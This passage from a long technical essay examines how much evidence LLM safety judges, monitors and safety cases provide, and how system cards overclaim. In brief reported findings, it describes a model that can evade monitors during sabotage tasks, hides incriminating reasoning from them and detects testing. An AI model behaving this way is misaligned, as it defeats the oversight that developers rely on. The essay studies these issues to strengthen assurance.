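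In one example, each leg of the argument alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and both together left 4.5%. That is a substantial improvement, but a smaller one than the drop to 1.4% that multiplying the doubts would have given.

In other examples, a successful verification reduced the confidence that the tests had given. This happens because verification is certain to succeed if the specification is wrong but may fail if it is right, so success makes a wrong specification more likely. If the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, success also makes a faulty oracle more likely, which makes the test results weaker evidence. Successful verification is also some direct evidence that the system is good, so whether confidence rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

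In one set of Littlewood and Wright's values, the oracle and the specification each have an 80% chance of being right. Under their formula, adding the second leg then lowers confidence if the correlation between the oracle and the specification being right exceeds about 0.63. If the oracle and the specification are always right or wrong together, doubt rises from 8.8% with tests alone to 10.4% with both legs. Littlewood and Wright suggest that such strong dependence may be implausible and take no position on how often the effect occurs in practice.

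A single leg can have the same problem. In an example they found by numerical search, 17,921 tests without a failure reduced confidence in the system from 99.6% to 66.8%. The tests raised the probability that the oracle was faulty from 0.6% to 47%, because a perfect record was much more likely with a faulty oracle than with a working one.

Two LLM judges could produce this effect if the software that sends them answers fails. Suppose a first judge that almost never raises false alarms passes 200 answers in a row, which looks reassuring. The health judge then passes all 200 as well. Since it flags 5% of safe answers, the chance of this is at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,000, if it is working properly. If the developer had initially put the chance that both judges were receiving blank text at just 1%, that explanation would now be nearly 300 times as likely as the judges having received the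 actual answers, and the first judge's passes would provide almost no evidence of safety.

### A proof checker beside a judge

*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied an LLM judge and a very different check to the same items. In the proof assistant Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. The paper collected 1,527 formal statements, each labeled for whether it was faithful to an informal version. The judge compared the two versions. Separately, automated tools searched the formal statement alone for signs of trouble that the kernel could confirm, such as a counterexample or assumptions that contradict each other.

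The judge was right on 84.5% of the statements. The published figures imply that it passed about 13% of the unfaithful statements and flagged about 20% of the faithful ones, so its pass had a likelihood ratio of about 6.3. The machine check flagged only 47 statements, 45 of which were labeled unfaithful. The other two were exercises labeled faithful, but both were false when *n* = 0, so the check had arguably found mistakes in the labels.

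Those 45 were about 5% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, an error that no check of the formal statement alone can detect. A lack of machine-checked objections therefore had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05.

Of the 45, the judge had passed 5, or 11%, which is close to its overall miss rate, so the two checks seem to have made nearly independent errors. But when Che and colleagues let the machine check overrule the judge, it changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better, which raises the likelihood ratio of a pass from about 6.3 to 6.5. The machine check caught about 4% of the judge's misses. A second judge that caught 40% of them would have helped much more, even if its errors were heavily correlated with the first judge's. Adding the machine evidence to the judge's prompt did not help either (accuracy was 84.0%),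 so a fixed rule outside the judge is the better way to use such evidence.

The health assistant could gain more from a program that compares doses with an approved table, if wrong doses are a large part of what the judge misses. Suppose they account for 4 of the 10 misses, and the program catches all 4 without false alarms. The ratio for all health answers then rises from 9.5 to about 16. The combined check is now very strong for doses but no better for answers that play down an emergency, so the developer should report a separate ratio for each.

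### Having people check some of the passes

Physicians can also review some of the answers that the judge passed. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, give a formula for the error rate among the answers that nobody reviews:

remaining error rate = π × (1 − R) / (1 − b),

where π is the error rate before review, *R* is the share of errors that the review covers and *b* is the share of answers reviewed. In the running example, 10 of the 9,415 passed answers are unsafe, so π is 0.11%. If physicians review a random 5% of the passes, they should expect to cover 5% of the misses, and the error rate among the rest stays at 0.11%. If they instead review the 5% that look most suspicious and these include 4 of the 10 misses, the rate falls to 0.07%.

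The developer needs some way to rank the passes. Gulati and Wunder compared two methods on maths problems, using open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. One used the probability that the judge gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct. The other used a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the judge's internal activity. With 5% of answers reviewed, the probe found more errors in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points. It worked less well on a dataset it wasn't trained on, so a developer would have to train it on labelled answers from the assistant's own use, including enough unsafe ones to learn from.

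A targeted review removes more unsafe answers, but only a random sample can show how many remain. A developer who can do both should draw the random sample first and keep its results separate from those of the targeted review.

Human review is only partly independent of the judge if both use the same policy. A physician who applies the health assistant's policy to the child's question about dressing a burn will pass the answer, as the judge did, because the policy has no rule about signs of abuse. Asking some reviewers who haven't been given the policy whether anything about the conversation worries them would test for this kind of missing rule.

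### Evidence from different systems

Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, shows how to keep track of several checks on one system. Huang applied four checks to 456 recordings of an AI agent handling telephone customers' problems. The benchmark's own outcome-based scoring failed 231 of them. Adding a check against the company's rules raised the number with at least one flag to 391. Adding a check that the agent had grounds for its actions raised it to 401, and adding a monitor that predicts failures from the early part of a recording raised it to 407.

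The monitor and the outcome scoring both flagged 161 recordings, compared with 93 expected by chance. Huang counts them as one source of evidence instead of two, because the monitor had learnt from the outcome scores. Both also tended to miss the same kind of violation. In 30 recordings the agent restored a phone line after seeing that its contract had ended, which the rules forbid. The outcome scoring passed 22 of these, and the monitor flagged none. A version of the monitor trained on labels for that rule flagged 22 of the 30. Two safety judges that learnt from the same labels could likewise agree because of those labels, even if different companies built them.

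No check flagged the remaining 49 recordings, but Huang does not treat them as evidence that the agent followed the rules, because each check tests for only one type of failure. Huang also proves that a limit on how often a check flags a system does not limit how often the system breaks the rules, so the developer also needs a limit on how often it does so without being flagged. For the health assistant, checking a random sample of passes could provide that limit.

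Finally, Huang does not allow evidence from one deployment to be used for another without an argument that it applies there. A deployment includes the model, prompt, policy, tools, permissions and users, and changing any of them may change the system's behaviour. For example, a gate that blocks requests to restore a line after its contract has ended rules out that violation on a system where every such request goes through the gate. The 30 violations on the system without a gate still count as evidence about that system.

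The same restriction applies to combining checks. Suppose the health judge passed answers from last month's assistant and physicians sampled answers from this month's. The developer cannot multiply the two results as if they were about the same answers. To combine them, the developer must either have evidence that the update did not change the kinds of mistakes the assistant makes or run both checks on the current version.

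## How published safety claims come to exceed their evidence

A developer can measure a judge's errors carefully and still publish a sentence that the measurements do not support. Most readers see only one line in a system card, or a summary of that line, rather than the validation set or the log of verdicts. Several people have edited the text by then, and the result is often an overclaim, which is a conclusion that is stronger or broader than the evidence given for it, even if it is true.

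### Five edits that turn a verdict into a safety claim

The two sentences in each row below differ by a single edit. All of them are about the health assistant.

| Edit | Supported wording | Overclaimed wording |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the judge | The judge passed 94% of the answers. | 94% of the answers were safe. |
| Widening from tested prompts to all use | The judge flagged 6% of the answers to 2,000 test questions. | The judge flags 6% of the assistant's answers. |
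| Reading no flags as no harm | The live filter flagged no answers about doses in March. | The assistant recommended no dangerous doses in March. |
| Citing agreement as accuracy | The judge agreed with one physician on 95% of the answers. | The judge is right about 95% of the answers. |
| Citing validation done on other data | The judge missed 10% of the unsafe answers to adults' questions. | The judge misses 10% of unsafe answers. |

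In the running example, 99% of the answers are safe, so the overclaimed sentence in the first row makes the assistant look worse than it is. It is still an overclaim, because nobody measured the share of safe answers. If the judge missed more unsafe answers and flagged fewer safe ones, the same edit could make the assistant look better than it is. A reader who sees only the edited sentence cannot tell whether it understates or overstates the assistant's safety.

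Edits that remove qualifications from a safety claim make it shorter and easier to read, which may be why editors accept them. Suppose the judge flags none of 500 answers to adults' test questions, and validation on similar answers shows that it catches half of the unsafe ones. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1.2% of such answers are unsafe. After a few edits, the summary reads "The assistant answers health questions safely". This omits both the 1.2% limit and the restriction to adults' questions, even though the test provided no limit for children's questions.

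*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety arguments to a model that Stephen Toulmin proposed in the 1950s. In this model, data support a claim through a warrant, the reason the data bear on the claim, and backing supports the warrant. Rebuttals list the exceptions, and qualifiers express how probable the claim is. For a pass from an LLM judge, the warrant is that the judge can recognise unsafe answers, and the backing is the judge's validation study. The statement "94% of the answers were safe" gives the number and the conclusion but omits the warrant, backing, rebuttals and qualifiers.

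### The Nimrod Review and the habit of confirming safety

Safety engineers learnt that a whole safety case can overclaim after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. In passages that Hawkins quotes, Haddon-Cave calls the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. The company and officials had the required document, but it was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Haddon-Cave wanted people to remember that safety cases are about "managing risk, not assuming safety".

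Hawkins describes three related faults in current practice, drawing on Haddon-Cave and on Nancy Leveson, a prominent critic of safety cases. The first is confirmation bias, where authors assume the system is safe and look for evidence that agrees. The second is after-the-fact assurance, where they write the case once the system is finished, when it is too late to influence the design and there is more pressure to show that the system is safe. The third is that some authors treat the case as paperwork, and nobody uses it after approval.

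Confirmation bias can be mistaken for careful checking when people review an LLM judge's flags but not its passes. Suppose physicians check all 585 of the health judge's flags and clear the 495 false alarms. Every correction is justified, and the reported unsafe rate falls from 5.85% to 0.9%. But because nobody has checked the passes, the corrections could only lower the rate, which favours the developer. Here the result is close to the true 1%, but if the judge had missed half of the unsafe answers, the same procedure would have reported 0.5%.

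Hawkins proposes a process in six stages:

1. Write one layer of the argument about the system's risks.
2. Look for challenges to it.
3. Decide how to address them.
4. Carry out those decisions, then return to the first stage for the next layer.
5. Submit the case to independent review, possibly more than once.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the case when something changes.

The top claim in a safety argument is a proposition to test. In Hawkins' example, the claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and each term has a definition. The pump is the one described in a named design document, "adequately safe" means that every risk is as low as reasonably practicable, and "routine use" means use according to the user's guide. If someone later shortens the claim to "the pump is safe", readers can see that "adequately" and "for routine use" are missing.

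Hawkins argues that engineers need a better process more than they need new notations or software. The pump example illustrates the process, but it is not evidence that authors who follow it overclaim less. The second stage would still help with the health assistant, because the author would have to ask what could show that dangerous doses are common before citing the judge's passes as evidence that they are rare. Collecting more passes couldn't show this, but having a pharmacist check some of the existing ones could.

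Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that safety cases for the most advanced AI models mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, by contrast, the argument rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues accept that the evaluation methods are rigorous, but warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely rubber-stamps a decision. One published framework they criticise includes the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", which no test result could establish, and supports it with evidence but no argument.

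The comparison with aerospace is only partly fair. Engineers can calculate much of an engine's behaviour from its design, but nobody can predict a language model's rate of dangerous answers from its training plan. This is why Clegg and colleagues want the safety argument to focus on the checks. However, a developer can begin those checks while the assistant is still changing. If physicians label answers from early versions, the developer can use the results to change the design, for example by having the assistant copy doses from a table.

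### Wording in two system cards

Two system cards from September 2026 contain both careful wording and wording that goes further than the evidence beside it.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra opens with a list of findings, including that the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". OpenAI repeats this headline in a separate safety overview. The sentence after the headline limits it to a comparison with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on difficult requests drawn from real use and from people trying to provoke unsafe behaviour. The warning that error rates on these requests do not represent average traffic appears later, beside the results.

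The main measure is the safe completion rate. In the part of the card that reports it, OpenAI mentions "graders" but does not identify them, give their error rates or say whether people checked their verdicts. People supplied some of the difficult requests, and outside testers attacked the model, but neither shows how often the graders are wrong. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol therefore assumes that the graders err about equally often on both models. Fiedler's experiments with exam questions showed that this assumption can be badly wrong.

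The names of safety measures scored by an LLM judge don't mention the judge. A "safe completion rate" sounds like the share of completions that are safe, and Anthropic's "harmless response rate" has the same problem. An author has to add a few words each time to remind readers that the rate is based on the judge's verdicts. OpenAI does this for tests with images, where it measures whether responses "are classified as safe".

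OpenAI is also careful to report flags, not confirmed misbehaviour, when it compares Astra with Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. OpenAI gives this as one reason for calling Astra "better aligned". But the number of flags would also halve if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitor caught half as much of it. The same overview reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When told to, Astra can sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

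OpenAI points out that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that its other evaluations found fewer violations of safety restrictions. So some of the improvement is probably real. To find out how much, OpenAI could have people label a random sample of unflagged tasks from each model.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a statement that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and signs that the model can detect when it is being tested. Later that month, it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. The dated change log lets readers who have already quoted the card see what has changed.

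Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 states several unfavourable results in its executive summary. The harmless response rate on single requests was slightly lower than for Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations the model did worse on surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in products, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The summary does not identify the grader, give its error rates or mention any human check of these results, so someone who reads only the summary would not know that such rates depend on a grader.

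Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of" a jailbreak (an attack that gets around its safeguards) of critical severity. This describes the result of a search, so "There are no critical jailbreaks" would be an overclaim. Even the careful version means little to readers who do not know how hard the testers looked.

Both companies mention chance when a result gets worse. OpenAI reports that image tests generally improved and that the decline on hate "is not statistically significant". Anthropic reports that results on election integrity were slightly lower "but within the margin of error", and that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. Neither sentence includes a significance test or a margin of error for the improvement. The omission is small, but considering chance only for declines makes a summary too favourable.

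Developers can qualify their claims more than this. In the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the claims about dangerous misalignment range in confidence from "very unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely". These phrases are qualifiers in Toulmin's sense, and because they are part of the claims, anyone who quotes a claim in full also quotes its qualifier. The list also includes specific ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

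### Tracing claims to their grounds

Comparing each claim in a long document with its evidence takes a lot of work. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, does this for the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. Two annotators collected every statement about what the system could or could not do, or about a threat OpenAI had reduced. They then worked out what requirement each statement seemed meant to satisfy and settled the final list with a third expert, ending with 74 claims and 22 requirements.

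Support for the requirements was very uneven. The requirement that GPT-5 should have little or no chemical or biological capability was supported by 29 claims, and half of the evidence concerned the safeguards around the model. "GPT-5 shall be fair" was supported by only one claim, a score on the BBQ benchmark, and the card never defined fairness. For a requirement about continuing research into emotional dependency, Khuu and colleagues found no evidence that directly supported the claim. They also note that much of the benchmark material and evaluation code is confidential, so outsiders cannot rerun the tests.

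For nine of the 22 requirements, GPT-5 only has to do better than earlier models, or no worse. Good evidence that a model is safer than the last one can still leave open whether either is safe enough. Several of the headlines for GPT-6 Astra are also comparisons of this kind.

The annotators reconstructed the requirements, and some are doubtful. One requires GPT-5 to "maximize its self-improvement capabilities within a defined scope", although OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a possible danger. The number of claims is also a poor measure of support, since one good experiment can outweigh ten weak ones. The study covers only one card, now more than a year old.

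Khuu and colleagues draw each argument as a small diagram. The fairness diagram has a conclusion ("GPT-5 is fair"), a strategy (measuring bias with benchmarks) and evidence (the BBQ result). If the evidence were missing, the diagram would show an unsupported conclusion. With the BBQ result included, the diagram is complete, even though one benchmark score falls far short of establishing that a model is fair.

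In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) calls this kind of mistake the "container fallacy", which means treating the existence of a record as proof that it contains what an investigator needs. The benchmark tests for it with records of AI agents' decisions. The task is to judge whether the records establish eight things about a decision, including who acted, on what authority and under which policy. Solozobov built 64 synthetic cases and damaged the records in controlled ways, so the construction of each case determines the right answers. The overclaim rate is the share of cases in which a scoring method rates the records as establishing more than they do.

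| Scoring method | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|
| Accept if a trace of the agent's steps exists | 75% |
| Accept if the records follow the expected format | 75% |
| Accept if a ledger exists | 50% |
| Check each property separately | 0% |

The 75% depends on how many cases Solozobov chose to damage and how, so it does not estimate how often real companies overclaim. The perfect score in the last row also calls for caution, because Solozobov developed that method too and its average accuracy on individual properties was only 56.25%. A useful comparison needs both the overclaiming score and the accuracy, since a method that always answered "insufficient" would never overclaim either, just as a judge that flags everything never misses an unsafe answer.

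The fallacy also applies to the logs of LLM judges, although DEMM-Bench did not test LLM judges. A log entry that contains only "safe" for answer A shows that a check took place, but it resolves none of the assurance deficits of a pass.

### Overclaims against judges

Critics of judges can also overclaim. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove that some safety policies cannot be enforced perfectly by any program that checks outputs, including an LLM judge. The theorem rules out only perfect enforcement, so citing it as proof that judges do not work would be an overclaim, and Amer and colleagues explicitly reject that reading.

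This argument applies to a model that could produce any finite string of text. A policy is "decidable" if some algorithm can correctly tell, for every string, whether the policy forbids it. A perfect guard would be such an algorithm, so an undecidable policy has no perfect guard. Every guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many strings, because if it were wrong about only finitely many, a programmer could in principle add those strings as exceptions and make it perfect.

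One undecidable policy forbids exactly those programs that would ever perform a harmful action. The theorem's relevance to health advice is less clear. Amer and colleagues prove a similar result for messages that would lead their reader to do harm, but only for an idealised reader who carries out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Real models also stop at a maximum length, so they have a finite number of possible outputs. A perfect guard for those outputs exists in principle, though perhaps nobody knows how to build it.

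Even where the theorem applies, it does not put a lower limit on the average error, because infinitely many strings can have a tiny total probability. For any probability distribution over outputs, some finite list of strings covers all but one in a million outputs. A guard that passes only the permitted strings on that list never passes a forbidden output, and it wrongly blocks at most one output in a million. Such a guard exists, but building it would require knowing which strings on the list are permitted. The theorem is therefore no evidence that the health judge's miss rate is high or low.

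| Supported wording | Overclaimed wording |
|---|---|
| No guard can enforce an undecidable policy perfectly on every possible string. | LLM judges cannot make a system safer. |
| Four judges did little better than chance on attack outputs that another judge had flagged. | Safety judges are no better than a coin flip. |

The second pair refers to *A Coin Flip for Safety*, whose balanced test set left out the plain refusals that judges find easy.

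Amer and colleagues also warn against relying on a low average error when someone is trying to defeat the guard. If a share α of uses comes from an adversary who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. With one adversary in 1,000 uses and a 20% success rate, a forbidden output gets through at least once in 5,000 uses on average, even if the guard makes no errors on the other uses. They recommend replacing "never" in such requirements with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. They also ask anyone who proposes a safeguard to distinguish what they have proved from what they have measured and what they only expect.

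### When a model reviews the safety case

Independent review should catch overclaims before publication, but it is slow. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. The paper tests whether language models can review assurance cases written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

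Four models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, reviewed three safety cases and one security case. Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard, such as whether the structure is correct or the premises are strong enough to support the conclusion. Three prompt styles, each run five times, brought the total to 960 reviews. The cases had no agreed list of flaws, so two of the researchers settled on a scoring guide and one of them rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness.

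With detailed prompts, the reviews were mostly informative and coherent. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged that a case for a drug pump included no evidence for its claim that overdoses had been dealt with. But all four models sometimes reported problems or cited parts of the diagram that did not exist. They also sometimes missed duplicate labels in a diagram when told to list them all, a task a short program could do without error. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the reviews.

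The models also scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were similar, but agreement between models was close to chance (Fleiss' kappa between −0.16 and 0.15). Kappa treats scores of 2 and 3 as a complete disagreement, so it may exaggerate the differences. A more serious limitation is that the ratings describe what the reviews contain, not which flaws they missed. The study therefore provides no miss rate, and without one we cannot tell what it means when a model finds nothing wrong with a safety case.

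*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Lehman of NASA (2025), had already criticised the evidence for related uses. It identified 14 works that proposed using language models to write parts of assurance arguments, suggest defeaters or translate arguments into formal logic. Eight described a study of how well this worked. Some of these studies quizzed models about notation, although the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce what people had written. One of these had a model look for defeaters to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and reported that the model fully identified more than half of the known defeaters.

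Graydon and Lehman object that the models may have seen the published examples in training, and that small academic examples provide little evidence about full-sized safety cases. They conclude that none of the studies had demonstrated efficacy. Yu and colleagues later used cases that also came from published papers, the largest with 76 elements, so the same objections apply. Models have improved greatly since both studies, but their efficacy on unseen, full-sized safety cases still needs to be measured.

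Graydon and Lehman argue that having a person supervise the model, which is the usual answer, is a different task from reviewing, and that nobody knows how well people do it. A reviewer who starts from a fluent report may think less about the argument than one who starts without a report. Graydon and Lehman also suggest comparing models with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters for human reviewers.

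Using a language model to review a safety case built on an LLM judge's passes is also circular. The case has to show that a language model's verdict of "safe" can be trusted. The reviewing model's acceptance is another language model's verdict, so it provides little evidence unless such verdicts can be trusted. The judge and the reviewing model may also share mistakes, as two judges can.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the safety case has a serious flaw, and the reviewing model accepts 90% of sound cases and 60% of flawed ones. The model is then 1.5 times as likely to accept a sound case as a flawed one, so its acceptance lowers the chance of a serious flaw only to about 22%. This likelihood ratio may fall if the developer revises the text after each objection until the model accepts it, as it does when an assistant redrafts an answer until the judge passes it.

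A model's objections are more useful than its approval because people can check them. If the objection is that the validation study used last month's prompt, an engineer can look up the date, however reliable the model is in general. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a section titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which a Claude model reviews an assessment of Claude models. Readers can check specific criticisms in such a review against the rest of the report, but they should give the reviewer's approval little weight unless somebody has measured how often it misses flaws.

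A developer can estimate how often a model misses flaws in safety cases by planting flaws in copies of a sound one. One copy might omit the validation study, another might cite a different version of the judge, and a third might widen a claim about adults to include children. If the model catches all of 30 planted flaws, its miss rate for flaws of those kinds could still be as high as 10%, by the rule of three. The test doesn't measure the miss rate for kinds of flaws that nobody thought to plant.

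## How to grade a pass from an LLM judge

By this stage, the developer of the health assistant may have a miss rate, some rewording tests and a second check. To tell readers how much evidence a pass provides, the developer could combine these into one figure, such as 96% confidence that answer A is safe. Researchers have studied ways to calculate such figures for assurance cases since the 1990s, but safety engineers still disagree about whether the results mean anything.

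### The dispute over a single figure

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of these methods for NASA. Typically, an analyst assigns numbers to the evidence at the bottom of the argument, and a formula uses them to calculate confidence in the top claim. Graydon and Holloway recalculated the published examples and then changed the inputs. Nine methods gave implausible results, and the other three had no example that the researchers could adapt.

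One method uses evidence that engineers have eliminated two hazards to calculate confidence that a system is safe. The analyst also enters their confidence that the list of hazards is complete. When Graydon and Holloway entered 99.9%, the method gave 90.0% confidence in safety. When they entered 0.1%, which means that the list almost certainly omits a hazard, it still gave 86.4%. The result stayed high because, in the published example's table of probabilities, the premises had at least an 80% chance of being adequate even if the list was incomplete. With the same formula, someone could be almost certain that the health assistant's policy omits serious harms and still be 86% confident that the assistant is safe.

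Another method scores each claim from −2 to 2 and averages the scores. Graydon and Holloway tested it on an example with ten hazards. Nine were fully dealt with, and the responsible engineer thought the tenth probably wasn't. The claim that the system is safe scored 1.85. When they merged the nine hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 1.25. A developer could therefore inflate the score by splitting the harmless topics into many separate claims.

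Graydon and Holloway object that nobody had shown the figures to be trustworthy, since most proposals offered only a worked example. Few proposals specified how much confidence would be enough to put a system into use. Graydon and Holloway do not conclude that the probability theory is wrong.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a different problem, which is that high confidence in a claim requires even higher confidence in each component it depends on. The paper applies two rules from Bloomfield and Rushby to the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its AI system offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven components. One rule multiplies the confidence in each component, and the other adds up the doubts. For 95% confidence in the claim, both rules require about 99.3% confidence in each component (p⁷ = 0.95 under the first,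 seven equal doubts totalling 5% under the second). The paper describes this level as extremely difficult to achieve for any of the components.

Many practitioners distrust such figures. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantified confidence, one had a positive view, and the rest had no opinion or gave unclear answers. Ten said the results are hard to interpret, since a figure like 82% does not show whether a system is ready for use. All 19 relied on review, and 12 had experience with defeaters. One of them reported that looking for defeaters had revealed about 25 new problems in an organisation that was already producing safety cases.

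The interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks, and at least 12 of the 13 critics had never used a quantitative method on a real system. So the interviews are better evidence of what engineers will accept than of whether the methods work.

Bloomfield and Rushby responded to the criticisms in December 2025. They no longer recommend either of their two rules for general use, because confidence in the top claim always came out very low and hardly depended on the actual argument. Instead, the assessor chooses a formula that fits the way the supporting claims relate to each other. For three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%, the options include:

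| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and their relationship is unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Product | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Average | 85% |
| They all remove the same doubts | Highest of the three | 90% |
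| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

Bloomfield and Rushby answer Graydon and Holloway that nobody should calculate confidence until the argument has passed a logical review. A reviewer who was almost certain that the list omitted a hazard would reject the argument at that point. As in their example with two legs, they also multiply by the confidence in the side condition, which here is that the list is complete. This gives far more sensible results, 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9% and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

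The new method handles the extreme cases well but leaves much to judgement. The same three inputs can produce anything from 55% to 99.7%, so the result may depend more on the choice of formula than on the evidence. Graydon and Holloway wanted experiments or historical studies, but Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with derivations and worked examples. The method also does not help with the cyberattack claim. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication is exactly right there because each step depends on the one before it, so each of the seven components still needs 99.3%.

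Bloomfield and Rushby mainly use the figures to compare arguments and find weak points. In one example, engineers test software with an oracle that nobody has evaluated. With invented probabilities, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3. If the engineers first make sure that the specification is easy to test, the oracle is more likely to be correct and the ratio rises to about 7.5. The probability that the software is correct after a pass hardly changes (from 99.5% to 99.85%), so only the ratio shows how weak the original test was.

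When grading a pass from an LLM judge, it helps to separate counted figures from estimated ones. A miss rate comes from counting labelled answers, and another team can repeat the count. Confidence that the policy covers every serious harm is an opinion, and multiplying it by a miss rate would make the result look more precise than it is. The developer can instead report the likelihood ratio as a number, with its uncertainty, and use a grade to describe how far the conditions behind that number hold.

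### Existing ways to grade evidence and tools

Assurance engineers usually assess whether evidence is trustworthy and relevant to the claim. Graydon and Holloway point out that evidence is strong or weak only in relation to a particular claim, although three of the twelve methods rate evidence on its own. A pass from the health judge may be good evidence that answer A follows the written policy but poor evidence that the answer is safe for a child whose weight nobody mentioned. A grade should therefore apply to a pass as evidence for a stated claim, not to the judge in general.

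Checklists for trustworthiness can also mislead. One of the methods has four questions about a hazard log, including whether someone other than its author verified it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagine a log written by one engineer and verified by another, both with a long record of incompetence. The file documents their training and their record, so the log could get top marks. Similarly, an LLM judge could have a validation study, a fixed version and a published Judge Card even though the study found that the judge misses half of all unsafe answers.

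Engineers in the car and aircraft industries face a similar problem when they use software to check other software. If a checking tool could miss an error, they have to justify relying on it, a process called tool qualification. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers consider whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error or let one through, and how likely they are to prevent or notice that fault. The less likely they are to do so, the more evidence they need to justify relying on the tool.

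In aviation, DO-178C defines when a software tool needs qualification, and DO-330 describes how to qualify it. For the most critical software, a tool that could miss errors needs more rigorous qualification if engineers also use its results to justify skipping other checks.

By these criteria, a judge that releases health answers without human review would need demanding qualification, because it can miss errors without any sign that it has, and its pass replaces a physician's check. Bloomfield and Rushby list tool qualification among the side conditions that a step in an argument may need, and the validation study serves as a judge's qualification. Engineers usually expect a qualified tool to work as specified, but an LLM judge is expected to miss some unsafe answers, so its qualification has to include a measure of how many.

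*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ladder for language models that write or check software. The ladder links each kind of evidence to the strongest claim it can support.

| Level | Evidence | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Demonstrations or selected examples | The task is feasible in the cases shown. |
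| E2 | A controlled benchmark with fixed data, baselines and repeated runs | The system does better or worse than others on this benchmark. |
| E3 | Tests in real software projects, with security checks that match the threat | The system is effective on the sampled projects. |
| E4 | Records of real use, including costs, incidents and maintenance | The system has a certain usefulness and risk in the observed setting. |

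The ladder ranks evidence by its setting, not its results, so a judge that misses half of all unsafe answers could still reach E4. Lin, Zhou and colleagues also note that a large benchmark can be more precise than a small deployment, and that even records of real use leave uncertainty about rare events. They add that the evidence required depends on an agent's authority, so evidence that is sufficient for an agent that only reads and explains code is not sufficient for one that can change shared projects. A judge's authority also varies, since one developer may use it to sort answers for reviewers and another may use it to release answers without review.

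Official guidance on automated evaluation is recent. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for voluntary use. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how to design, run and debug evaluations that are graded automatically, often by an LLM.

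In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to a judge's misses. If a judge missed 3 of 186 unsafe responses in a fixed set, the claim that it misses about 2% of such responses in general needs an uncertainty interval and a reason to think that the set is representative.

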